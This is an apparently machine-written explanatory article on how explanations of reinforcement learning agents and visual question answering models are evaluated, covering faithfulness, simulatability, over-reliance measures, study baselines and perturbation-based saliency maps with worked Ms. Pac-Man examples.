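# Evaluating explanations of reinforcement learning agents and visual question answering models

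## Agents, visual question answering models and what counts as a good explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence research tries to show people why a trained machine learning system gave a particular output or how it tends to behave. Neural networks are hard to explain because they compute their outputs using a very large number of learned weights, which no one can read as reasons. Researchers have tried to explain them with heat maps, decision trees, charts, short videos and written sentences. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers on agents alone. An explanation needs separate tests for whether it is true of the system and whether it helps anyone.

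Researchers have done much of that testing on two kinds of system. A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions over time, for instance in a video game or a driving simulator. A visual question answering (VQA) model answers ordinary-language questions about an image.

### How an agent picks an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, it receives a description of its situation (the state) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number for how good or bad the outcome was. The agent chooses its actions with a policy, a rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the return, which is the total reward over time.

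In the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, Pac-Man runs through a maze eating pills while ghosts give chase. Eating a power pill turns the ghosts blue, and Pac-Man can then eat them too. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) gave their agent 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, 20, 40, 80 and 160 for successive blue ghosts, and −10 for dying.

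Suppose that Pac-Man stands at a junction, in a position invented for this example but with their rewards. The left path has a bit of empty corridor, then a power pill, then a ghost that will have turned blue by the time Pac-Man reaches it. The right path has one normal pill with a dangerous ghost just behind it. To keep the sums short, the example allows no further choices in the corridors and stops counting after three steps. Agents usually discount later rewards, here by a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. An action's Q-value is the expected discounted total reward from taking that action and following the policy from then on.

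| Action | Rewards, step by step | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 5, 20 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 20 = 20.7 | 20.7 − 17.83 = 2.87 |
| Right | 1, −10 | 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 | −8 − 17.83 = −25.83 |

The last column also uses the value of the state, which is the expected return if the agent keeps following its policy. If this policy goes left nine times in ten, the value is 0.9 × 20.7 + 0.1 × (−8) = 17.83. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, or A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) in the notation of OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, an introduction to the field. Q-values and advantages can differ greatly. If Pac-Man were about to eat four blue ghosts whichever way it turned, both Q-values would be high and both advantages close to zero, because the choice would hardly matter.

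A real agent has no such table and must learn its estimates. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent slightly corrects an estimate after each step of play. Suppose its estimate for "left" is 10. It goes left, receives no reward, and reaches a state whose best action it currently rates at 23. The new value for "left" would be 0 + 0.9 × 23 = 20.7, but with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate moves only a tenth of the way there, to 11.07. Atari games have far too many possible screens to list, so a neural network computes the Q-values from the pixels and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Other algorithms train a network to output a probability for each action, along with an estimate of the state's value. In both cases, the numbers are estimates and can be wrong.

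Knowing an agent's rewards isn't enough to predict how it will play. Normal pills are worth the least in the scheme above, but the agent that Septon and colleagues trained on those unmodified rewards concentrated on them because the maze holds so many. Missing penalties matter too. The agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) received a reward of zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it. Its saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the screen that most affect the output, indicated that it was not tracking a nearby ghost.

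### What a VQA model takes in and returns

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the open-ended form of the task, in which a model must accurately answer any question about a given image. They released about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. According to *Survey of Visual Question Answering* (2017), ten people answer each question, and a model's answer earns full marks if at least three of them gave exactly that answer, or a third of the marks if only one did. About 40% of the questions call for a yes or a no, and most other answers are a word or a short phrase.

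Such short answers made it practical for a model to choose from a fixed list instead of generating language. According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016), the 1,000 most common answers covered as much as 80% of the answers in the test set, so a list of those answers would leave out only about a fifth.

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) examined a 2016 model of this sort. In outline, one network in such a model turns the picture into a grid of regions, each represented by a list of numbers, and another network turns the question into numbers. An attention layer scores every region against the question, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and blends the regions in proportion to those weights. A final layer turns the blend and the question into a probability for each of the 1,000 answers.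 (The 2016 model also put attention weights on the words of the question.) Plotting the weights over the picture gives an attention map. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model has to compute the weights anyway, which is partly why attention maps are popular as explanations.

General vision-language models now do visual question answering. They take images and text and write text, so there is no list of permitted answers and no single score that represents the answer. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) adapts heat maps to these open-ended replies, using models such as LLaVA-1.5, which joins an image network to a language model through a small connecting network. The study first examines the old question of whether the models rely on the image at all, by measuring how far the probability of an answer falls when the visual information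 is missing.

Agents and VQA models share a literature partly because one funder paid for work on both. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started its Explainable AI programme in May 2017. Gunning (2016) had listed the programme's two challenge problems, data analytics and autonomy, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective applicants. In the agency's own account, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) write that DARPA chose these problems because they represented two major categories of machine learning, supervised learning and reinforcement learning, and matched two defence needs, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. Of the 11 teams building explainable systems, three worked on both problems, three on autonomy only and five on data analytics only.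 Several of the analytics teams tested their systems on VQA, while autonomy teams used Atari and strategy games. DARPA also required every team to run experiments with human users, because it believed that no automatic score could establish whether an explanation works.

### Why agents are harder to explain

From the outside, an agent looks much like a classifier because it takes in a state and outputs an action. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this is why heat-map methods built for classifiers are so easy to apply to agents. They also list ways in which the two differ.

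One difficulty in evaluating explanations of agents is the lack of known correct actions. Every question in the 2015 VQA dataset comes with ten human answers, but nobody has written down the correct move for each screen of *Ms. Pac-Man*. Someone judging an explanation of a VQA mistake therefore knows that it was a mistake, whereas an agent's odd move may be a blunder or a sound plan that the observer hasn't followed. The agent's own Q-values can't show which it is, because they might be wrong too. The lack of labels also limits which explanation methods can be used, since some draw on a labelled training set.

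Actions are also hard to explain because the reasons for them can lie in the future or the past. At the junction, the immediate rewards favour going right, by 1 to 0. The rewards that favour going left come one and two steps later, and the blue ghost alone accounts for 16.2 of the 20.7 points. A heat map of the current screen might highlight the power pill and the ghost, but it could not show that the agent expects to eat one and then the other. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the role of the past with an agent in a small grid world that turns right because it picked up a blue key some moves ago and now needs the blue lock. In another of their examples, an agent crosses ice, at the risk of a large penalty, because it ranks speed above safety, a preference that can't be seen from the square it stands on.

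All of this applies beyond old games. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that current "agentic" systems are based on large neural networks that developers build or fine-tune with reinforcement learning.

### One decision or overall behaviour, built in or added later

A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why Pac-Man went left at a junction, while a global explanation covers behaviour as a whole. For an agent, a global explanation might be a policy summary, which is a short set of clips chosen to show how it plays. Saulières finds no agreed way to classify work in the field, and adds an intermediate category for explanations of a particular sequence of moves.

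Work on VQA models has mostly used local explanations. In *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium*, a retrospective by one of the DARPA teams, Ferguson, Batra and colleagues (2021) tested a global explanation they wrote by hand. They told people, among other things, that the system is almost always right when the answer is a sport, an animal or a location, and almost always wrong when it has to read letters or numbers. When predicting whether the system would answer correctly, people who had these rules were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 61.4% for people without them, a small but statistically significant gain.

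Explanations are also usually divided into intrinsic and post-hoc, a division *TREX* (2026) still follows. An intrinsic explanation comes from the model's own structure, as when a small decision tree picks the actions and can be read directly. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. Post-hoc methods work on systems that were not designed to be explained, but their explanations may not match what the model does. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a decision tree trained to imitate a neural network agent. The tree never quite matched the agent's performance, so studying the tree means studying a slightly different player. Making the tree deeper earned more reward in a Mario game but made its decisions harder to follow.

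Reward decomposition is an intrinsic method that splits an agent's Q-value into separate predictions for each type of reward. The agent adds these predictions up to choose its action, so a bar chart of them shows the numbers it used. Septon and colleagues argue that this makes reward decomposition more faithful to the agent than a saliency map. That seems right, but the chart doesn't show what on the screen led the network to predict 16.2 points from ghosts.

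### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output. Many papers, including *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), call it fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. The two are easy to confuse in practice because people can rate an explanation highly without anyone having examined the model.

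Checking faithfulness usually means changing something. A counterfactual is a changed input paired with the model's response. For example, a researcher could remove the ghost from the right-hand corridor and see whether the agent still goes left. Gajcin and Dusparic use the word more narrowly, to mean the input closest to the original that produces a chosen different output. A refused loan applicant, for example, might want to know what to change so that the next application succeeds.

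The VQA model that Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied illustrates how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. When asked "Is it raining?", the model often answered "no" whatever the image showed, because "no" was the most popular answer. A written explanation for one of those answers might be that the sky is blue and nobody has an umbrella. If the photograph does show this, the explanation describes the picture accurately and most people would accept it. But the sky and the umbrellas can't be why the model answered "no", because it would give the same answer for a photograph of a downpour.

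Usefulness is how much an explanation improves what people do, such as predicting the model's behaviour or spotting its errors. Gyevnar and Towers complain that studies of agents too often ask participants how satisfied or confident they feel, which yields little more than opinions. They want researchers to measure "actionability", the power of an explanation to change human behaviour. Usefulness is a stricter standard, because a change can be for the worse. For example, a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept wrong answers, which is called over-reliance.

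Simulatability, one part of usefulness, is fairly easy to measure. It is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's behaviour. For an agent, the observer might pick its next action from a list, though Gyevnar and Towers warn that the action can be easy to guess and that a single step gives little information about a long plan. For a VQA model, the observer predicts the exact answer the model will give, even if that answer is wrong.

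An explanation can be faithful and still fail such a test. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed some of their participants a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers themselves hidden. The bars came straight from the model's output, so they were almost certainly a faithful report of its confidence. They made no statistically significant difference to how well people predicted either the model's answers or its failures. The study covered only seven questions, so it might have missed a small benefit, but another result suggests why the bars helped so little. A small neural network trained to predict the model's failures from the top five confidences alone was right 61.43% of the time, while always guessing "correct" would have scored 58.29% in the human task. A network trained on the confidences for all 1,000 answers reached 81%, so the chart apparently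 left out most of the useful information. Practice helped people far more than the bars did. After 50 examples with immediate feedback, people guessed the model's exact answer 51.11% of the time, compared with 21.27% for people who had no feedback.

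## Choosing a test that fits what the explanation is for

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' confidence bars did not help people predict a VQA model's behavior, but a developer who suspects the model is overconfident would still want to see them. A result like theirs applies only to the task tested. Anyone planning or reading an evaluation has to determine, roughly in this order, who will use the explanation, what question it answers, what it should help that person do better, and which measure would show the improvement.

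### The user, the question and the improvement

In spring 2025, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to design experiments that others could reuse. In their report on the meeting, *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly choose different measures for different users.

A developer uses explanations to fix a model, so the main measure is how well the model works after the fix. One group at Dagstuhl outlined a study in which medical experts correct a tumour classifier's mistakes and researchers then retrain and rescore it. Some of the experts would work without explanations as a control group, because their corrections might improve the model anyway.

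An auditor checking whether a hiring system is fair needs to understand the system accurately, which requires faithful explanations that cover many cases. Stumpf and colleagues also want auditors to report that they trust the system. This is an odd target, since a good explanation of an unfair system ought to lower their trust. For a nurse deciding which patient gets an available intensive care bed, the measures are whether the nurse picks the right patient and follows the system's advice only when it is right.

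The question comes next. Take Pac-Man at the junction again, with a power pill on the left and a dangerous ghost on the right. Each question about the agent suggests its own test:

- Why did it go left? Someone who has understood the answer should be able to say what the agent is trying to achieve.
- Why didn't it go right? They should be able to say what would have to change for the agent to go right.
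- What if the ghost were gone? They should be able to predict the agent's move in the changed position.
- What will it do next? They should be able to predict the next move, or the next few.

People who use a VQA model often want to know whether to believe its answer. The test of an explanation is then whether they accept the model's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, therefore ran a separate experiment for each kind of usefulness. They had language models write short explanations of household electricity forecasts, using a method that had earned high quality scores in earlier work. Language models also stood in for the human readers. The stand-ins judged how large a forecast's error was, predicted how the forecast would respond to a changed input,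 applied what they had learned to a new case without an explanation, and tried to spot inputs unlike the training data. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of these tasks, and on the last one they seemed to make the stand-ins worse at flagging unreliable forecasts. People might respond differently, but researchers could give them the same tasks.

### Measures of what people do

Gyevnar and Towers collect objective measures for explanations of agents. The first four in the table below test whether an explanation helps someone debug an agent, and the next two test whether it helps people and agents work as a team. Time taken serves both purposes. Their examples come from a small grid world where the agent controls a soldier defending a villager against skeletons.

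| Measure | Example | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Pick the soldier's next move, such as north or attack | Easy to check; works in any environment | Can be easy to guess; awkward with very many actions; explains little of a long plan |
| Goal | Pick the soldier's overall aim from a list | Easy to score; copes with changes in the environment | Needs several reward functions and an agent trained on each |
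| Sub-goal | Pick the aim of the next few moves, such as crossing the nearest bridge | Explains much more of a long task | No agreed definition, so researchers may have to label sub-goals by hand |
| Change that would alter the action | Pick a change, such as moving the villager closer | Easy to check; works in any environment | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Team score | Count the reward that the soldier and a human-controlled villager earn | Generally easy to measure | A team can do well without an explanation |
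| Conflict between team members | Count how often they block each other or attempt the same job | A practical problem in real teams | Hard to measure |
| Time taken | Time each answer or task | Easy to measure | Very noisy; not necessarily linked to effectiveness |

Most researchers have asked people to predict an agent's next action. In the study *ReShap* (2026) describes, for instance, participants read an interpretable version of an Atari agent's policy and work out which action it would take. This test suits explanations for a teammate who has to react to the agent's next move, but it suits explanations for a developer less well. An agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, and nobody wants to read an explanation of each.

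Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tried the goal measure on 100 people. They trained four *Ms. Pac-Man* agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and blue ghosts, one for staying alive and one for losing a life quickly. Because they had set the rewards, they knew the correct answers. But one explanation method showed the rewards that the agent expected over the next 40 steps, and only the agent trying to lose a life ever expected negative ones, so participants could identify it from a minus sign alone. The design would work better with goals that people can't tell apart by such a cue.

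The same study illustrates a problem with using response times to evaluate explanations. Towers and colleagues found no significant difference in response time between right and wrong answers for three of the four explanation methods. For the fourth, right answers took longer, perhaps because people who thought harder did better. If a new explanation slowed people down, an evaluator couldn't tell from response times alone whether it was confusing them or making them think.

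Team score is the closest of these measures to practical benefit, though a team with a strong agent may score well with any explanation or none. Moll and Dorsch (2025) reviewed work from 2017 to 2025 in *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* and found that researchers rarely measured whether people's decisions improved.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

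An explanation such as "Pac-Man will go left to reach the power pill" lets people predict the next action correctly even if they don't understand the agent. This problem is called leakage, and it affects the other prediction tasks too. A description of the agent's goal reveals the answer when people are asked to predict that goal, and a counterfactual explanation usually contains the change that people are asked to find. An explanation that leaks may still be a good one, since a teammate may want to know the agent's next move, but it needs a different test.

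One remedy is to ask about something the explanation leaves out. Towers and colleagues asked people to name the agent's goal, and one of the explanation methods they included only stated the agent's next action in a sentence.

Another option is to remove the explanation before the test. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) does this by having one model learn from explained examples of another model's answers, then predict that model's new answers without explanations. Researchers could test people in the same way. This works for explanations meant to improve someone's mental model, or their understanding of how the system works. It can't test an explanation meant only to help with the case at hand.

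Written reasons are harder to deal with because they nearly always hint at the answer. "The sky is blue and nobody has an umbrella" gives away the "no" to "Is it raining?" without stating it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, try to correct for this in the scoring. An observer, in their case a language model, predicts the model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two:

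gain = share right with input and explanation − share right with input alone

adjusted score = (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations) / 2

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. For those 90, the observer is right 60 times from the input alone and 90 times when it also has the explanation, a gain of 33.3 percentage points. For the other 10, it is right 6 times without the explanation and 5 times with it, a loss of 10 points. The unadjusted gain over all 100 is 29 points, but the adjusted score is the average of the two groups' changes, (33.3 − 10) / 2, or about 11.7.

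*Evaluating Explanations* objects that it is unclear how averaging solves the problem, and the invented figures support this objection. The entire positive score still comes from explanations that gave the answer away, and half of the result depends on 10 examples. Real data can be even more unbalanced. Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. The comparison with the input alone is the more dependable part of their method, and any simulatability study can use it to measure how many of the model's answers people would have guessed without an explanation.

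### What people report

Many studies ask people what they think of an explanation, either instead of giving them a task or as well as giving them one. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two such judgements. Independent researchers judge explanation goodness with a checklist, looking at the explanation out of context. Explanation satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system. The version of the satisfaction scale in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) has eight statements, such as "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works", and people rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale.

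Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this scale was never meant for untrained users, and they wrote their own 30-item survey. Some of its statements are about simulatability, such as "I could not follow the agent's decision-making process", but even these measure only what people believe they can do. When 286 people answered multiple-choice questions with an agent's help, their survey scores correlated at 0.56 with their trust in the agent and at only 0.15 with their accuracy.

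Trust questionnaires also need careful interpretation, because they measure an attitude rather than whether people rely on a system. Someone may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. The *ReShap* study includes a "trust calibration" task in which people watch clips of two agents and rate their trust in each from 1 to 5. These ratings can show whether people trust one agent more than the other, but the researchers would also need to know how much trust each agent deserved to show that people's trust was calibrated.

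There is still a good case for collecting ratings, because they are cheap to collect and people may not use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them. Ratings are also more informative alongside a behavioural measure. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an explanation can leave people with strong but wrong beliefs about an agent, which may be worse than no explanation, and a researcher can only find such people by comparing confidence with accuracy. The case against relying on ratings alone is that they vary with the wording of the questions and who answers them, and that they did not track accuracy in Towers and colleagues' study.

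Results from behavioural measures depend on the task, and most researchers use tasks that are convenient to run online. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of reliance, found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers and that many of the tasks had little to do with the participants' expertise. An explanation that scores well on such tasks may not help a radiologist or an engineer. Even so, researchers should use behaviour to judge whether an explanation works, and ratings to help explain the result.

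### Technical tests first, then people

Most explanations need a technical test of faithfulness, such as masking the parts of an image that a heat map marks as important. Ratings and performance can't replace this test, but they are also needed because it can't show whether anyone understands the explanation.

Stumpf and colleagues recommend first running technical tests of fidelity and stability, where stability means that similar inputs with the same output get similar explanations. This order saves money and makes the results of tests with people easier to interpret. If people do badly with an explanation that nobody has checked, the cause could be that it was false or that it was unclear. If they do well, the explanation may simply have told them something useful about the image. Stability is the less decisive check because some models treat nearly identical inputs quite differently,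 and a faithful explanation of such a model would have to change as well.

In some human studies, the explanations don't come from a model, so they can't be tested for faithfulness to one. Silva and colleagues wrote all their explanations by hand. Their results are about how people respond to different formats, and can't show that any existing method produces explanations of that quality.

A trial run should come before the main study. Silva and colleagues tried out versions of their study on 54 people, and as a result raised the pay, added a screening quiz and modified the explanations. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) also includes registering the plan online beforehand, which makes it harder to search the results afterwards for a measure that happened to improve.

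### Counting right and wrong acceptances

A person advised by a model can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Suppose a VQA model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right, and a user accepts 65 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Model is wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |

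User accuracy is the share of answers the user judges correctly, here (65 + 10) / 100 = 75%. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers the user accepts, 20 / 30 = 67%. Under-reliance is the share of right answers the user rejects, 5 / 70 = 7%.

This user's accuracy of 75% is only five points higher than the score from accepting every answer, so accuracy alone makes the user look more careful than they are. It can also hide a rise in over-reliance. If a persuasive explanation led the user to accept all 70 right answers and 25 of the wrong ones, over-reliance would rise to 83%, but accuracy would stay at 75% because the five extra mistakes would cancel out the five extra successes. Accuracy also depends on how often the model is wrong. With the original acceptance rates and a model that was right only half the time, the user would score 63%.

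A study should therefore report results for the model's right and wrong answers separately, and include enough wrong answers to do so. For the tumour study, Stumpf and colleagues suggest about 3 mistakes in 20 images, so that the experts don't lose faith in the model. That gives researchers only about three chances per person to observe over-reliance, so they would need a lot of people.

All three measures are harder to use with agents, since most situations in a game have no known right move. Researchers have to either test only situations where one move is clearly better or use the final score instead.

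Published figures for over-reliance are hard to compare because studies define it differently. Many researchers ask people for their own answer first, then show the model's answer and let them revise. Here is one way in which the 100 questions could have turned out, with the labels that Raees and Papangelis found in three schools of research:

| User's first answer | Model's answer | Final answer | Questions | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
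|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
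| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies took the traditional view, which gives the 67% calculated above. Another 10 took the appropriateness view, which leaves out the 12 questions in the last row because the user had already made the same mistake and may not have been influenced by the model. This view replaces over-reliance with two other figures. Relative AI reliance is 75%, because the user switched to the model's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where the user started out wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is 56%, because the user kept their answer in 10 of the 18 cases where they started out right and the model was wrong. The remaining two studies took the dominance view, in which "over-reliance" can be beneficial.

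Raees and Papangelis use two definitions of over-reliance. Their text defines it as accepting incorrect advice. Their formula counts only the right first answers that people changed to wrong ones, and divides that count by all the cases in which the person and the model first disagreed. The formula would give 8 / 38, or 21%, for the same user on the same questions.

The two-step procedure gives more information, but it also makes people think before they see the model's answer, which they may not do in ordinary use. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some researchers avoid these definitions and instead test whether the person and the model together do better than the person alone. In the example, the user and the model together score 75%, compared with 68% for the user alone, even though the user accepted two-thirds of the model's mistakes.

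### What to compare the explanation with

A score means little unless another group does the same task without the explanation. That group should see everything else the first group sees, including the model's answer if the task is to judge it. Mohseni and colleagues (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, found that most studies use such a baseline. Gyevnar and Towers recommend it because it shows how well people can do by guessing. For some studies, they also suggest telling that group what the agent will do next, but not why, to test whether the reasons add anything.

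A second group should get an explanation with no useful content. Mohseni and colleagues trace this idea to an experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy people more than none. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiments with language models as readers, the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content.

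The empty explanation can be a placebo, which restates what people already know, or a random one, such as a heat map with arbitrary highlights. A placebo is usually safer, because random explanations can mislead people and lower their scores, which makes the real explanation look better than it is.

A third group should practise with feedback and get no explanation. People learn a good deal from seeing the right answers, as they did in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, and a researcher could easily credit the explanation with that learning. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared real explanations with placebos and with practice alone. In the study, 189 people chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to get the most money over their lives. Everyone practised on 10 cases and saw the best ages after each.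 The practice-only group saw nothing more. The placebo group also read, for example, that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefit in the long run. The group given real explanations read, for example, that the person will live long and so should file later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then did 10 new cases without help.

The group with real explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group with practice alone. The difference from the placebo group was statistically significant (p = 0.0025), but the difference from practice alone was not (p = 0.07). The group with real explanations also earned larger bonuses for accuracy than both other groups. If Shymanski and colleagues had compared real explanations only with placebos, the benefit would have looked more certain than it was. The real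 and placebo explanation groups were equally satisfied with the agent.

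## Making saliency maps for agents and checking that they track the network

Many saliency maps for agents show how much the network's output changes when part of the screen is hidden. To make one, a program hides each part of the screen in turn, runs the agent's network again and colours that part according to the size of the change. Perturbation methods like this need only the agent's inputs and outputs, so they work on almost any agent that takes images.

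### Ways of hiding part of the screen

Occlusion, the most basic version, slides a small square of one colour, such as black, across the screen. Call the original screen s, the screen with the square on it s′, and the action the agent chose on the original â. The score for the covered pixels is then

score = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

At the *Ms. Pac-Man* junction, going left had a Q-value of 20.7. If a black square over the power pill cut that to 5, the pixels under the square would score 15.7.

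Object masking hides one whole object at a time, such as a ghost. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) credits Iyer and colleagues with a 2018 version that uses the same subtraction. The resulting map is easier to read than one made of scattered pixels, but the method needs a way to find the objects first.

Painting over part of the screen also adds something to it. A black square has edges, and in a dark maze it may look like an empty corridor. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues therefore use a blur. Their program blurs a copy of the frame and blends it into the original around one point, so that the blur is strongest there and fades out over several pixels. Blurring the ball in *Pong* makes the agent less certain where the ball is. The score adds up the squared changes in the policy's output for every action:

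score = ½ × [(change for action 1)² + (change for action 2)² + …]

A second map uses the change in the estimated value of the state, ½ × (V(s) − V(s′))². The program tests every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 frame, which takes 256 extra runs of the network, and then enlarges the result. It blurs only the newest frame, but the agents have a memory, so the map can miss something an agent saw earlier and still relies on.

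Two popular methods from image classification hide many places at once. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, describe how both work on an agent. RISE makes N random masks, often thousands, which leave each part of the screen visible with probability p. It runs the agent on every masked screen and scores each pixel by

score = sum over masks of (Q-value of â on the masked screen × visibility of the pixel) / (p × N)

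Each pixel's score is roughly the average Q-value over the masks that left it visible. LIME divides the screen into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and blacks out combinations of them. It then fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output from the superpixels left visible, and uses that model's weights as the scores.

Puri and colleagues thought that earlier methods for agents highlighted too much. In one of their chess positions, the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps two black pieces. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so both the subtraction and the blur method's value map mark it as important. Removing one black pawn improves a different bishop move and doesn't affect the chosen one, but the squared changes in the policy still mark the pawn as important.

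Their own method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is meant to leave out both the queen and the pawn. It works as follows:

1. Convert the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(Q) over all actions).
2. Calculate Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), the fall in the chosen action's share when the feature disappears.
3. Leave out the chosen action and rescale the shares of the others to add up to 1. Measure how much hiding the feature changes these rescaled shares, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL. It is 0 if nothing changes and grows with the difference.
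4. Calculate K = 1 / (1 + D_KL), which is 1 if the other actions keep their relative shares and approaches 0 as they change.
5. Combine the two: score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp). This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low.

### The same two objects under both formulas

Suppose Pac-Man can go left, right or up, and the agent gives these actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. It goes left. Hiding a ghost changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and hiding a piece of fruit changes them to 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30. The table uses these probabilities as SARFA's shares and as direct inputs to the blur method's formula.

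| | Ghost hidden | Fruit hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 | 0.0025 + 0.0225 + 0.04 = 0.065 |
| **Blur method's score** | **0.07** | **0.0325** |
| Δp | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Right and up, rescaled (originally 0.67 and 0.33) | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.14 and 0.86 |
| D_KL | 0 | 0.59 |
| K | 1 | 0.63 |
| **SARFA's score** | **0.46** | **0.09** |

Both formulas score the ghost highest, but the blur method gives the fruit almost half the ghost's score, while SARFA gives it only a fifth. Hiding the fruit hardly changes the probability of going left. It mostly changes the agent's second choice from right to up, and the blur method counts that change in full. SARFA's scores are therefore more useful for explaining why the agent went left, though the blur method's may be more useful for finding out what the policy as a whole responds to.

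The blur method as published would probably reverse the order. Greydanus and colleagues apply their formula to logits, the raw outputs that the network turns into probabilities, because this gave sharper maps. If the logits here are the logarithms of the probabilities, the ghost scores 0.64 and the fruit 1.57. Logarithms respond to ratios, and hiding the fruit divides one small probability by four and triples another. (A network could produce the same probabilities from other logits, so the exact scores would vary.)

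SARFA can go wrong too, because the exponential in step 1 magnifies differences between Q-values. If the Q-values are 20.7 for left and −8 for right, left's share is almost 100%. If hiding an object cut left's Q-value to 10, that share would still be above 99.99999%. SARFA would therefore score the object at almost zero, while simple subtraction would give it 10.7.

Anyone implementing SARFA should also use the formula from Puri and colleagues. The appendix to Huber and colleagues' paper defines K as the divergence, which may be a slip in the write-up. With that definition, the ghost in the example would score 0 and the fruit 0.09.

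### Randomising the network

A map can look sensible merely because it highlights whatever stands out on the screen. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2018, for image classifiers, and called it a sanity check. Huber and colleagues ran it on agents:

1. Make a map of one state using the trained agent.
2. Replace the weights in the output layer with random numbers, and make a new map of the same state.
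3. Randomise the next layer as well and make another map. Continue back towards the input until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

If a map depends on what the agent learned, the similarity should fall sharply. Huber and colleagues measured similarity in three ways, by comparing the maps' pixel rankings, local structure and edges. They checked that pairs of completely random maps scored close to zero. They also compared each new map with a reversed copy of the original, since a map whose signs have all flipped still has the same pattern.

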